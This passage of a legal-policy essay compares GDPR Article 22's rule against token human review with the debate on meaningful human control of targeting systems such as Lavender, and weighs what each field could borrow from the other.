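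The legal consequences differ as well. If an official spends only 20 seconds on each name, the decisions to stop benefits are solely automated under the GDPR. The office then needs a law that authorises such decisions and provides safeguards, and claimants can have a person reconsider the decision and may recover the missing payments. No comparable rule for targeting depends on whether the officer's approval was meaningful. Lavender, as described, produces a list of proposed targets and does not fire anything, so it also seems to fall outside the description of an autonomous weapon that diplomats agreed on in September 2026. The duties to verify targets and spare civilians apply in any case.

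Suppose that senior commanders knew the error rate, accepted it, and understood that others would hold them responsible. The system would then be carrying out their reasons, however bad, so on the philosophers' tracking and tracing account it could be under meaningful human control even if the officer at the screen merely rubber-stamped its output. This uncomfortable result helps a prosecutor identify the people who made the important choice, but it is little use as a test of whether anyone checked the names.

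### What each field would gain and lose

Data-protection authorities could learn from the weapons debate to look beyond the reviewer and ask who tested the program, who knew its limits, and whether that person accepted responsibility for its use. The answers would reveal faults that no analyst can see in a single file. But if the authorities adopted the weapons standard in full, a manager who understood the program and set sensible limits could count as the human in control of thousands of refusals. Applicants could then be refused without anyone considering their case, and without the safeguards that apply when nobody has.

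The most valuable part of the data-protection standard for weapons is that it does not count token human involvement. A similar rule for weapons would apply to the officer who has 20 seconds to review each name, even though a definition based on what the machine can do alone would exclude that case. It could also require armies to record what reviewers examined, as the Amsterdam ruling in effect requires of companies.

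Diplomats could borrow just one rule from Article 22: a person's approval of a target should not count unless that person had the time, information and authority to refuse. Copying the rest of the article would do harm. Its exception for automation authorised by national law would let a government permit its own army to automate decisions, and an army could avoid obligations under the article's structure by adding a reviewer. The exceptions for contract and consent have no use in war.
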